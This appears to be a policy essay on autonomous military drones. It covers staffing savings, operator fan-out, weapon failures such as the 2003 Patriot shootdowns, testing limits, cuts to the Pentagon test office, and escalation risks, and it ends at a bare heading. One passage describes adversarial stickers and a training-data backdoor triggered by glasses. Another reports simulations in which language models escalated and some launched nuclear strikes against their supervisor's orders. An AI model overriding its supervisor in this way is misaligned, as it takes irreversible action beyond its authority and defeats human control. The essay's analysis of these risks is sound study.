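A patrol by the Global Hawk, a large, high-flying reconnaissance drone, needed about 260 people, of whom some 160 were imagery analysts. Software that sorts images could therefore save far more labor on these patrols than software that flies the aircraft.

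### Shortages and retention pay

The Air Force has also struggled to fill its existing jobs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) that the Air Force had funding for 1,652 active-duty attack drone pilots in September 2019 but only 1,320 pilots, a gap of 20 percent. The gap for sensor operators was 28 percent, with 919 people for 1,277 positions.

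Hiring had barely narrowed the pilot gap, which was 22 percent in August 2015. Over the next four years the Air Force added 412 pilots, an increase of 45 percent, but the number of funded positions rose almost as fast, partly because the service wanted enough crews to give each unit regular breaks from combat. Units had been flying combat missions continuously and could train only while doing so.

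To keep its drone pilots, the Air Force offered bonuses of up to $35,000 a year. In fiscal 2019, about 60 percent of those who had completed their initial commitment accepted. The rate was 75 percent among pilots who had previously flown crewed aircraft and 53 percent among those trained only on drones. These figures may understate retention, because a pilot can refuse the bonus and stay anyway.

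A senior leader at one base told GAO that contractors paid sensor operators two to four times as much as the Air Force did. In every group of senior sensor operators that GAO interviewed, participants said the Air Force's financial incentives were too small to affect whether they stayed. But the reenlistment rate for first-term sensor operators rose from 42 percent in fiscal 2017 to 64 percent by May 2019, as the Air Force introduced new payments. The later figure represents only 77 of 120 people, and GAO did not establish that the payments caused the increase.

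The shortage also slowed the training meant to relieve it. The main training unit based its number of instructor positions on a course of 49 training days, although the course had grown to 83. It couldn't fill even those positions, so contractors provided 53 percent of the instruction, and 20 percent of it did not take place.

These figures are seven years old, but they show that modest automation might be enough to relieve a shortage. If software had let each pilot do the work of 1.25 pilots, the Air Force could have covered all 1,652 positions with the people it had. Each sensor operator would have had to do the work of about 1.4. These gains would not have required one person to fly a swarm. They also would not have cut the payroll, since everyone would have kept their job.

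### Teams for small drones

Small attack drones have much smaller teams, but a one-way drone can attack only once. In their CSIS paper on defining autonomy, Bondar and Mande count three to six people for a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through video goggles. Each drone involved has a pilot, including any scout drones. Another person watches the sensor and jamming data, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack.

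Defense One reported in October 2025 that the US Army's 101st Airborne Division needed four soldiers to launch a drone ambush: one to fly, one to watch for the enemy, one to carry the equipment and one to set up the antennas. Brigadier General McIntosh called this "the wrong math" and wanted drones that follow orders without a pilot.

Such software would replace the pilot, and perhaps the soldier with the antennas if the drone no longer needed a long-range link. The team would still need people to carry the drones and stand guard, so a team of four might shrink to two or three. Personnel costs per drone would fall much more if the same team could launch five drones at once, which it can't do while every drone needs a pilot.

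The Army is also saving labor without autonomy, by merging the jobs of drone operator and drone maintainer into one specialty so that the same soldier can fly a drone and fix it.

### Four kinds of saving

People who expect autonomy to save personnel may want lower payroll costs, fewer casualties, relief from recruiting shortages, or more weapons per soldier. Military leaders often treat these as one goal, although a change that achieves one can have no effect on another or make it harder to achieve.

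The military can cut personnel costs only by employing fewer people or lower-paid ones. In recent budgets the Pentagon has set aside roughly $180 billion to $200 billion a year for military pay and benefits. Eliminating every job in the drone force would barely reduce that total. *RPA Vector* (2014), the U.S. Air Force's 25-year plan for its drones, projected a drone workforce of 9,900 by 2017, including intelligence staff, which is less than 1 percent of the roughly 1.3 million Americans on active duty. The $54 billion that the Pentagon requested for its autonomous warfare group for 2027 equals more than a quarter of the annual bill for pay and benefits. Autonomy would have to replace far more people than the drone force employs to save that much.

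Automation can also lower the cost of each person. The Air Force long required its drone pilots to be officers and at first took many of them from crewed aircraft. The Army lets enlisted soldiers operate its Gray Eagle, a close relative of the Predator. The Gray Eagle takes off and lands automatically, and its operator controls it with a mouse instead of a stick. CSIS cites some estimates that training someone only to fly drones costs 95 percent less than traditional pilot training. Much of the saving depends on personnel rules, and the Army and Air Force have justified their different requirements more by the missions than by the aircraft.

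The argument that autonomy reduces casualties is stronger, but most of it applies equally to remotely piloted drones. Bondar and Mande use the example of an American F-15E that went down over Iran in April 2026. The United States sent 155 aircraft and hundreds of people to rescue its crew of two. Using a drone would have made that rescue unnecessary, whether it was remotely piloted or autonomous. Autonomy adds protection when operators have to be near the front, as small-drone teams usually do, because a team that doesn't have to fly its drone can leave right after launch.

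Using uncrewed systems to reduce casualties can require more people. General James Rainey, head of the Army's modernization command, said in a speech that a force adding such systems "might actually have an initial increase in the number of people", though they would be farther from the enemy. Macdonald and Schneider included the remark in *The Future Hands shaping the US's Unmanned Arsenal*, a 2025 podcast on American drone policy. An army could reasonably accept that trade, but it should then expect a higher pay bill.

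Recruiting shortages concern particular skills, so the Air Force might have enough applicants overall and still lack sensor operators. Autonomy eases a shortage if it replaces the scarce skill, but it also creates demand for software engineers and data specialists, whom private companies pay well. A service that already loses sensor operators to contractors may find engineers even harder to keep.

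Commanders use "more weapons per soldier" to mean a larger force with the same staff. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, told a conference in February 2025 that autonomous systems would "multiply the combat power without multiplying our manning requirements". He said the aim was not to replace warriors. If he is right, autonomy will give the military more combat power for its money without reducing what it spends on personnel.

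### How many drones can one person supervise?

In robotics, fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from neglect time, the time a robot keeps working usefully while nobody attends to it. The longer people can neglect a robot, the more autonomous it is by this measure.

Olsen later refined the idea with Stephen Wood. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related the number of robots to two quantities:

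fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot keeps working after a person has instructed it, including the time the person spends on it. Interaction time is how much of that period requires the person's attention. If a drone works for 10 minutes on two minutes of attention, it can be left alone for the other eight, which is its neglect time. One person can then handle 10 ÷ 2 = 5 such drones by attending to each in turn.

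In combat, the operator may need five minutes to understand what a drone has found and decide what it should do. The fan-out is then 10 ÷ 5 = 2. If the situation also changes so fast that instructions are good for only six minutes, the fan-out falls to 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2, and the operator can barely handle one drone. A unit that assigns five drones to each person because that works in transit will not have enough people in combat.

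Interaction time is hard to measure with a stopwatch because it includes the time an operator spends working out what a drone is doing. Olsen and Wood therefore proposed measuring fan-out and activity time, then using the equation to calculate interaction effort. This works well for comparing two control stations. If a new screen lets the same person run four drones instead of three, with the same activity time, interaction effort has fallen by a quarter.

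The equation gives a maximum, and people tend to manage fewer vehicles than it predicts. It assumes that drones need help one at a time. If each of five drones needs attention a fifth of the time, at random, two or more will need it at the same moment about 26 percent of the time. With three drones, the figure is about 10 percent. If each of the five needs attention half the time, as in the combat example, it is 81 percent. Real demands are also not random, since an enemy attack may require an urgent decision about every drone at once.

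The number of drones one operator can run, called the fan-out, depends on how much the operator trusts the software as well as on what the software can do. A drone may be able to work alone for eight minutes, but an operator who expects trouble after three will check it after three. An operator who trusts the software too much can run more drones but will miss more of their mistakes.

Measured ratios of operators to robots vary widely. Some robots need two or three operators each, while in other studies one person has supervised 12 to 16 robots. The studies with one supervisor for many robots are mostly evidence that supervision can be easy when the robots have well-defined tasks.

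### What the Air Force tried

In an early test at Edwards Air Force Base in California, one pilot flew four Predators at once. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strike Predators Now Fly in Fours* reported the test as a success, but the pilot could attack with only one of the four while the others circled. Each Predator also kept its own sensor operator, so although the number of pilots fell by 75 percent, the total number of people at the controls fell by only 38 percent, from eight to five.

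The Air Force soon planned around such ratios. *Air Force Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Plan 2009-2047* (Deptula, 2009), a July briefing by the general in charge of Air Force intelligence and a colonel from its drone task force, forecast how many pilots 50 Reaper patrols would need. With one pilot per aircraft, the service would need 570, with ten for each patrol and 70 for aircraft on their way to or from one. With pilots controlling up to four aircraft each, it would need 250 by 2012. If software also ran half the patrols by itself, 150 would be enough. The briefing listed the last saving as 64 percent, but 150 is 74 percent fewer than 570.

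The slide before the forecast used harbor cranes as evidence that automation reduces staffing. A traditional port had four operators per crane, while an automated one had a single operator for six cranes, a 24-fold reduction in operators per crane. But ports are more predictable than battlefields, since containers arrive on a schedule, cranes stay in one place and nobody is trying to deceive them.

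The forecast did not come true. In 2022 Lieutenant General James Slife, then head of Air Force special operations, still described the Air Force model as one pilot, one cockpit and one data link for each airplane. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFSOC Wants MQ-9 Reapers to Act As ‘Capital Ships’ For Smaller Drones* quotes him and reports that his successor, Lieutenant General Tony Bauernfeind, wanted to experiment with software that would let one person control three Reapers.

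A single crew controlled three Reapers in December 2023, according to *GA-ASI Demonstrates A2E Concept with AFSOC* (2024), a manufacturer's announcement published by ASDNews. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the special operations command planned to make this routine after replacing its old ground stations. The demonstration is good evidence that a crew can control three aircraft at once. Planners would also need to know how long a crew can do this, and what it does when two of the aircraft detect something at the same time.

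Even if the 2009 forecast had been right, it would have reduced personnel by less than it seems. Going from 570 pilots to 250 would have cut 6.4 pilots per patrol, or 3 percent of the 212 people in a patrol.

### Labor per hit

Counting the people in a crew misses another way in which autonomy can save labor. A crew that hits its target more often does more with each day of work. For a small-drone team:

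person-days per hit = crew size ÷ (sorties per day × hit rate)

A hypothetical crew of four launches 10 one-way drones a day. If 20 percent hit, the crew scores two hits, and each takes 4 ÷ 2 = 2 person-days. If terminal guidance raises the hit rate to 60 percent, an improvement about as large as Ukrainian units have reported, the crew scores six hits, and each takes 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, person-days. Labor per hit falls by two-thirds, while the crew stays the same size.

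Shrinking the crew would save less labor than raising the hit rate. At the old hit rate, a crew of three would need 1.5 person-days per hit, and a crew of two would need one person-day. For small drones, guidance that leaves the choice of target to a person may therefore save more labor than software that replaces the pilot.

Whether a higher hit rate saves money depends on how many hits the army wants. If it wants 60 a day, it needs 30 crews (120 people) at the lower rate and 10 crews (40 people) at the higher rate. It could cut 80 people, or it could keep all 30 crews and score 180 hits a day for the same pay bill. An army at war, with more targets than it can strike, will almost certainly keep the crews.

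Hardware matters more than labor in this example. The 101st Airborne's homemade training drone costs $740, according to Defense One. At a hit rate of 20 percent, the army uses five drones per hit, which cost $3,700. If a person-day costs $500, a round figure for illustration, labor adds $1,000. If guidance raises the hit rate to 60 percent, the drones for one hit cost about $1,230 and the labor about $330. The guidance would therefore save money overall at any price below roughly $1,900 per drone. About three-quarters of the gross saving comes from using fewer drones, so most of it would not appear in the personnel account.

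### Work outside the crew

Critics of the personnel argument say autonomy moves labor to less visible jobs instead of removing it. The Air Force's experience supports them. In 2014 it noted in *RPA Vector* that each additional patrol had needed more and more intelligence staff. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Balancing Act* reports that the service stopped expanding at 65 patrols partly for this reason. Michael Donley, then secretary of the Air Force, said the drones were collecting data at rates that "vastly exceed what our analysts can fully exploit".

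Even if one pilot could fly three Reapers, each aircraft would still send back its own video. Unless software also did the analysis, the Air Force would need as many analysts as before, and more if it flew more aircraft. *RPA Vector* called for tools to screen the video and alert analysts to the parts worth watching. Such tools could reduce the number of analysts, one of the largest groups in the table, though people would have to collect and label examples to train the software.

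Testing adds more work. The Air Force warned in the same plan that changing one part of a connected system can now affect many others, so engineers have to repeat old tests after each change. If a unit updates its drones' software every few weeks to keep up with enemy jamming, engineers have to repeat the tests just as often. They may work for a contractor far from the front, but their work is part of the labor needed for each hit.

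How much the added support work reduces the saving depends on the size of the fleet. In the small-drone example, the army would have to add eight support workers for every crew of four before labor per hit returned to two person-days. That seems unlikely for cheap drones. A one-way drone needs no repairs after its flight, and one team of engineers can write guidance software for 10,000 drones almost as easily as for 100. With 1,000 crews, the army could hire 1,000 more engineers and technicians and still use less than half as much labor per hit as before.

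It is much less clear whether autonomy reduces total labor for a small fleet of complicated aircraft like the Reaper than for a mass-produced attack drone. The Air Force expected multi-aircraft control to save 320 pilots across its 50 patrols. A few hundred additional engineers, testers and maintainers could easily offset that saving, and each might cost more than a pilot.

Contractors make it hard to tell whether autonomy cuts personnel costs, because their pay comes mostly from the operations and equipment budgets, not the personnel account. If the Air Force replaced 100 sensor operators with 100 contractors who maintain recognition software, its military personnel budget would fall, but the same number of people would be doing the work. This would appear as a saving in the Congressional Budget Office staffing estimates that CSIS used, because they include only military personnel.

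### Whether staffing fell

Even a real saving can disappear if commanders ask for more drones, and this is largely what happened. CSIS looked at two decades of Air Force reconnaissance and found no fall in personnel as drones arrived. The crewed U-2 spy plane fleet kept flying 16,000 to 17,000 hours a year through 2017, even though flights by the Global Hawk, a drone with similar missions, had grown to more than 32,000 hours by 2015. Predators and Reapers flew 385,000 hours in fiscal 2017, about six times as many as all crewed reconnaissance aircraft combined. The drones met demand that nobody could meet before, so their staff were added to the existing force.

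Supporters of autonomy can fairly answer that the force would have needed even more people without better technology. The Air Force's drone workforce grew nearly fivefold, from 2,100 in 2005 to a projected 9,900 in 2017. But patrols grew eightfold, from eight in 2005 to the 65 planned for 2014, so the number of people per patrol seems to have fallen from about 260 to about 150. The comparison is crude, because it combines two Air Force documents that may count different drones, and in 2005 the service was probably already training people for later patrols. The drop also can't have come from pilots flying several aircraft at once, because each still flew only one at a time. A larger force that spreads its managers and mechanics over more patrols would also need fewer people per patrol.

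According to GAO's audit, the total number of drone pilots the Air Force required rose by about 74 percent between fiscal 2015 and 2019. Part of that increase was meant to give crews time for training and rest, so it does not mean that each hour of flight had become harder.

No public audit or budget document appears to show that autonomy has reduced the number of people a military needs for the same amount of work. GAO studied personnel shortages, not the effect of automation, and CSIS studied aircraft that people still flew by remote control. The case for savings is strongest for the small drones used in Ukraine, but the available estimates cover hit rates and crew sizes, not the total labor required.

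The plan for one crew to fly three Reapers would allow a proper comparison. Auditors could count everyone who supports three patrols for a month, including analysts, engineers and contractors, first with separate crews and then with one crew controlling all three. They would have to keep flying hours constant, which may be the hardest part to arrange because commanders always want more.

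## How autonomous weapons fail

Autonomy saves time and labor partly by removing people who might have noticed a mistake, such as the officer who looks at a radar track for ten seconds or the second analyst watching the same video. Without them, more depends on whether the software is right.

An unintended engagement is an attack on a person or object that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The definition excludes crimes in which the weapon worked as intended, such as when planners send a drone to hit a crowded market and it does.

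### How a weapon picks the wrong target

Developers train recognition software by showing a neural network thousands of labeled images and adjusting it until its labels match theirs. The network then does well on scenes that resemble those images, but it may do badly on a tank under snow, or on a burned-out tank with children climbing on it. Even then, it will usually produce a label and a confidence score. A high score is little protection against error, because networks can give very high scores to wrong labels.

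The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 may have had this weakness. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it a preprogrammed tool "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects" (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). Simulated images are cheap to produce and come already labeled, but they include only the details somebody thought to add, such as the walls and glare at a gas station.

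An enemy can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, describes the standard experiments. In one, researchers added noise too faint for people to see to a photograph of a panda, and software labeled it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. In another, a few stickers on a stop sign caused software to read it as a speed limit sign. Attackers can also tamper with training data so that a system works normally until it detects a trigger. One team built a face recognition system that accepted anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses.

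The panda experiment required control over individual pixels, and an army can seldom control what an enemy's camera records that precisely. Stickers and paint are more practical, especially for an army that can test them on the enemy's software. Captured drones can supply that software. Some of the Russian drones sent against Zaporizhzhia failed to explode, and Meduza reports that the minicomputer in the one that killed three people was not encrypted. Ukrainian experts said they could examine the code and see what kinds of target it had been trained to attack. With a working copy of a recognition network, an army could test patterns until it found one that hid its launchers or made a bus look like a launcher.

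Developers can add deceptive images to the training set. According to Grey and Segerie, this makes a network more resistant to known tricks, but often less accurate on ordinary images and sometimes more vulnerable to other tricks.

Some errors begin before recognition, when a cracked lens or a drifting motion sensor feeds bad data to software that works correctly. The software may also contain a mistake that does no harm until a particular condition occurs. In February 1991 a Patriot air defense battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Congressional auditors traced the failure to a rounding error in the software's timekeeping that grew the longer the battery ran. After about 100 hours the error was a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 meters in that time, so the radar searched the wrong place and the battery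 did not fire. A similar error in a drone could put a friendly vehicle inside a target area, and a test that lasted one afternoon might not reveal it.

An autonomous weapon can fail even when all its parts work, because its instructions are too loose. The ten Ukrainian quadcopters that flew toward Bakhmut in 2024 had instructions to destroy everything they encountered, according to Small Wars Journal. A soldier would assume that such an order excluded the wounded, people surrendering and the soldier's own side, but software excludes only what someone has programmed it to exclude. Even a careful target profile, such as "armored vehicle moving inside this corridor", also fits a captured vehicle that friendly troops are driving back to their own lines.

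A single flaw can make every drone in a fleet fail at once. If each of 1,000 drones has a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong object on a mission, and their errors are independent, about ten will do so on each mission, in different places. But if they all run the same network, and the error depends on a condition they all encounter, such as low sun on wet roads, then all 1,000 will attack the wrong object on one mission in 100 and none will on the other 99. The average is ten errors per mission in both cases, but a commander could probably recover from ten stray attacks and not from a thousand. Human crews also share training and bad habits, but they rarely all make the same mistake at the same time.

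### When valid targets are rare

How often a weapon attacks the wrong thing also depends on how many non-targets its sensors pick up. The following numbers illustrate this and are not measurements of any real system.

A drone's software examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are valid targets. It catches 95 percent of the valid targets and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else.

| | Valid targets | Other objects | Total |
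|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 95 | 198 | 293 |

Of the 293 flagged objects, 95, or about a third, are valid targets. Yet the software has classified 9,797 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its manufacturer could truthfully advertise 98 percent accuracy. Most of the flags are wrong because valid targets are so rare that 2 percent of the other objects outnumber 95 percent of the targets. Statisticians call the share of valid targets among all objects the base rate.

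On a test range where half of the 10,000 objects are valid targets, the same software would flag 4,850 objects, and 98 percent of those flags would be right. A buyer who saw only that result would badly overestimate how accurate the drone's flags would be in a town. For 95 percent of its flags to be right in the original example, the software could wrongly flag only about five of the 9,900 other objects, or 0.05 percent, a 40-fold improvement.

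Taking a second picture of a suspected target rules out only some false matches. A false match caused by a shadow may disappear in the next picture, but a tractor that looks like a launcher from above will probably still look like one a second later.

In the example, a person who checks each flag has to make 293 decisions and wastes a lot of time. If the drones fire on every flag instead, they make 198 wrong attacks.

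### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries faced a far lower base rate than the one in the illustration. They were meant to stop ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board (2005) reported that they engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But they also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

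In the first incident, a Patriot battery guarding an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams died. In the second, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18C Hornet. The AI Incident Database, which reproduces The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), records that the system misclassified the aircraft and that the pilot died after someone approved the shot. According to the board, the system classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy one.

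The inquiry found several causes. The identification-friend-or-foe transponders on allied aircraft, which answer a coded radio signal, had "performed very poorly", as they had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed a fault in the Tornado's transponder. The batteries also received little information from other radars, so their crews had few ways to check what their own screens showed.

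The board's third finding was that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, when there is no time to discuss each track. But in 30 days the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The board recommended more operator control, with new displays, software and training to support it.

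The board estimated that there were millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, because so many batteries could see so many flights. The error rate was therefore very low by most standards. There were two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. But two of the 11 engagements the board counted against missiles and aircraft, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft.

The Patriot batteries had no air defense mission in that war. They attacked aircraft only because the system had placed the aircraft in categories that the crews were allowed to attack. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's test office, asked why the Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, since the coalition "ruled the skies", and said that crews who could not tell a missile from an airplane needed much more restrictive rules. But a rule against firing at aircraft would not have been enough without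 better identification.

The shootdowns are best described as joint failures of the autonomous weapons and their human operators. The software misidentified the aircraft, and the people with the power to stop it lacked the information and training to do so. The shootdowns are sometimes cited as evidence against only one of the two.

### Recent failures

The Zaporizhzhia strike is the best-documented failure of a newer weapon. According to Meduza, the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Kramer reports that local air defense officials said Russia had been aiming these drones at gas pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centers. So the software seems to have been searching for the targets its developers had specified, and the crash into a building, which killed three people, was a failure of navigation. The strike was also part of a deliberate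 attack on a civilian site, which would have been unlawful even with better navigation.

Outside observers cannot calculate an error rate from the strike because only Russia knows how many of these drones it launched and how many hit their intended targets.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson to describe a 2019 attack near Barisha, Syria. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, and most of their surveillance was focused on the compound. Recognition software from the Maven program detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in helicopters, which killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. The survivor, known as Barakat, says they were farm laborers on their way home from an olive press.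 The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. But nobody had established who was in it. A test that measured only vehicle detection would have counted this as a success.

No military appears to have published how often a fielded drone's software mistakes other objects for targets. The Air Force's DASH experiment of July 2025 did not measure misidentification, because it started from targets that people had already identified.

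### What testing can show

Showing that a weapon rarely fails takes a very large number of trials. If a drone completes 300 trials without a wrong attack, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its error rate is below about 1 percent. (The usual shortcut for this limit is three divided by the number of trials.) In the illustration above, an error rate of 1 percent would still produce 99 wrong flags. The Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties. To show that a new air defense system had a lower rate, testers would need about 60,000 sorties without an error.

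Trial results apply only to conditions like those tested. Ten conditions might affect a drone's camera and flight, including light, rain, height and how cluttered the ground is. With five levels for each, there are 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly 9.8 million, combinations. At a thousand tests a day, trying each one once would take almost 27 years.

Adaptability makes a drone harder to test. If a drone holds a fixed course, planners know its route in advance, and testers can concentrate on the conditions along it. An adaptive drone may fly around a storm and arrive over a village outside the plan, where its next action depends on what its sensors detect. Testers therefore have to consider sequences of events as well as single conditions. They also cannot list every condition, because the enemy will invent new ones after testing ends.

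Engineers can reduce the problem by limiting what the weapon may do outside tested conditions. They could program a drone not to attack if the light is too low, or if the drone has flown too high or left its assigned area. These checks are easy to test because they depend on a few measurements. It is much harder to write a reliable check for whether a scene looks unlike the training images, and the most dangerous surprises probably come from such scenes.

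Testers can run millions of cases cheaply in simulation, which works well for finding crude errors and checking that an update has not broken something that used to work. But a network trained in the same simulator may pass by relying on features that exist only there. Testers still need field trials with real weather, real jamming and a team of people trying to deceive the drone.

### The Pentagon's test office

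In the United States, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees such trials. Operational testing checks whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its technical specifications, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that opposes the cuts. A drone might meet its specifications by recognizing tanks in a set of images, but in combat it would have to find the right tank through smoke while a tired crew watches a poor video feed.

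In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and to end its contractor support within a week, The Washington Times (2025) reported. According to his order, the cuts would save more than $300 million a year, less than 1 percent of the roughly $54 billion that the Pentagon later requested for its autonomous warfare group. Hegseth argued that the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of good weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

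Delay does cause harm in war, and some of the office's work may well have been redundant. GAO's audit of the reorganization, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), partly supports both sides. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

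The Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) planned to oversee testing for 152 programs, down from 251 the year before, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. Its coverage is thinnest among programs on a fast-track purchasing route. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 such active programs, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that work. Outsiders will also see less of what the office finds, because the Pentagon was ending its public reports, as Terrill (2026) reported in August in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

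According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would give the same office the added job of ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The bill would also require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets, and would set up a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The repository might be the most valuable part, because serious accidents are rare and near misses would give investigators many more cases to study.

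### Senator Gallego's questions

On 12 June 2026, a week after President Trump ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego sent Hegseth six questions about it. Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire against American troops caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or the recommendations of targeting software. He also asked how the Pentagon would protect civilians in countries that host US forces, how regularly it briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether its autonomous warfare group had staff assigned to work on civilian harm.

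The other two questions were about sabotage. An accident that killed a host country's soldiers or civilians could lead its government to close bases or airspace to the United States. An enemy might therefore try to cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon so that it attacks the wrong people. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk and how it was balancing the risk against the speed of fielding.

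The letter cites no case of such sabotage, but the deception experiments make it plausible, and an enemy would need to succeed only once in the right place. The political effect is harder to predict. Britain stayed in the coalition after a Patriot killed the Tornado's crew, but it was fighting in that war, and a country that only hosts a base might react differently.

DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the current rules have prevented accidents or have applied to only a few weapons.

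### When opposing systems react to each other

So far, each weapon has failed by itself or alongside its own side's weapons, but two opposing armies' systems can also trigger each other. Grey and Segerie compare this with the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes and some shares briefly sold for one cent. Automated trading contributed to the crash, because programs reacted to price falls that other programs had helped cause. Autonomous weapons that had each passed their tests might likewise escalate a fight before anyone could intervene.

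In a simple example, two armies patrol a border with armed drones. Army A's software answers each attack with two attacks, and army B's answers every two attacks with one. If a false alarm leads to one attack, the exchange continues at a steady level, because 2 × ½ = 1. If B then changes its setting to answer each attack with one, the product is 2, so the number of attacks doubles each round and passes 1,000 after ten rounds. If A also answered each attack with one, the exchange would stay level.

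Neither army's setting is dangerous by itself, and either might do well in tests against a simulated opponent. The danger depends on the product of the two settings, which neither army can calculate because each keeps its own secret.

The comparison with markets has several limits. Trading programs react in thousandths of a second, but drones have to fly to their targets. A drone flying at 50 meters per second takes more than three minutes to cover 10 kilometers, so ten rounds of attack and reply at that distance would last over an hour. Armies also run out of drones. A commander with a working link to the weapons would probably have time to intervene, unless the weapons were much faster or already close to their targets.

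Markets are much easier to stop and repair than armed conflicts. In 2010 an automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped end a sharp fall in prices, and exchanges later canceled many of the most extreme trades. No one can pause two opposing armies at once or undo a strike that has killed people.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which people played governments in a future East Asian crisis, with autonomous weapons in wide use. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their own systems. Some used these settings to signal resolve, and the speed of the systems led to unintended escalation. A single exploratory game with imagined weapons can show how a crisis might go wrong, but not how likely that is. The signaling is still worrying, because an opponent cannot see a software setting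 and may notice it only when the weapons fire.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models, including GPT-4, acted as the leaders of rival nations while another model generated the consequences of their actions. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation, although peaceful actions were more common overall. In 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behavior in 12 newer models, and better reasoning did not prevent it. Some of these models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

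Grey and Segerie say that such studies found models more aggressive than human strategists. The 2024 simulation is poor evidence for that comparison because models played all the nations. It also involved political decisions, which a drone that matches images to a target profile doesn't make. As Wood and colleagues argue, a criticism of one kind of military AI may not apply to another. The findings matter most for software that advises commanders or assigns tasks to whole fleets.

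People have sometimes stopped a machine's mistake. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a computer warning of incoming American missiles and correctly judged it to be false. In 2003 the Patriot crews had a similar chance to stop a mistake, but they fired. Two cases are too few to estimate how often people get such decisions right.

### Fewer soldiers at risk

Leaders who send soldiers to war expect some to die, and voters may punish leaders for those deaths. This restraint weakens if machines do the fighting. Grey and Segerie cite studies suggesting that countries are more willing to start conflicts when autonomous systems can replace their troops. They add that soldiers can also limit a war while fighting it, because they may refuse an unlawful order, pity the people in front of them or get tired.

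Much of this argument also applies to remotely piloted drones, whose crews may be thousands of kilometers from the fighting. Autonomy strengthens it because a government short of pilots could still fight on a large scale, and with fewer people taking part, fewer could refuse or tell the press.

Uncrewed weapons can also make restraint easier. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone. Trump ordered a retaliatory strike, then called it off, saying that the expected deaths, about 150, were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If a crew had been killed or captured, he would have been under far more pressure to strike. Uncrewed weapons may therefore make governments more willing both to begin a small operation and to accept a loss without retaliating. Which effect is larger probably depends on the crisis, and a single example of either is not enough to tell.

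### People make mistakes too

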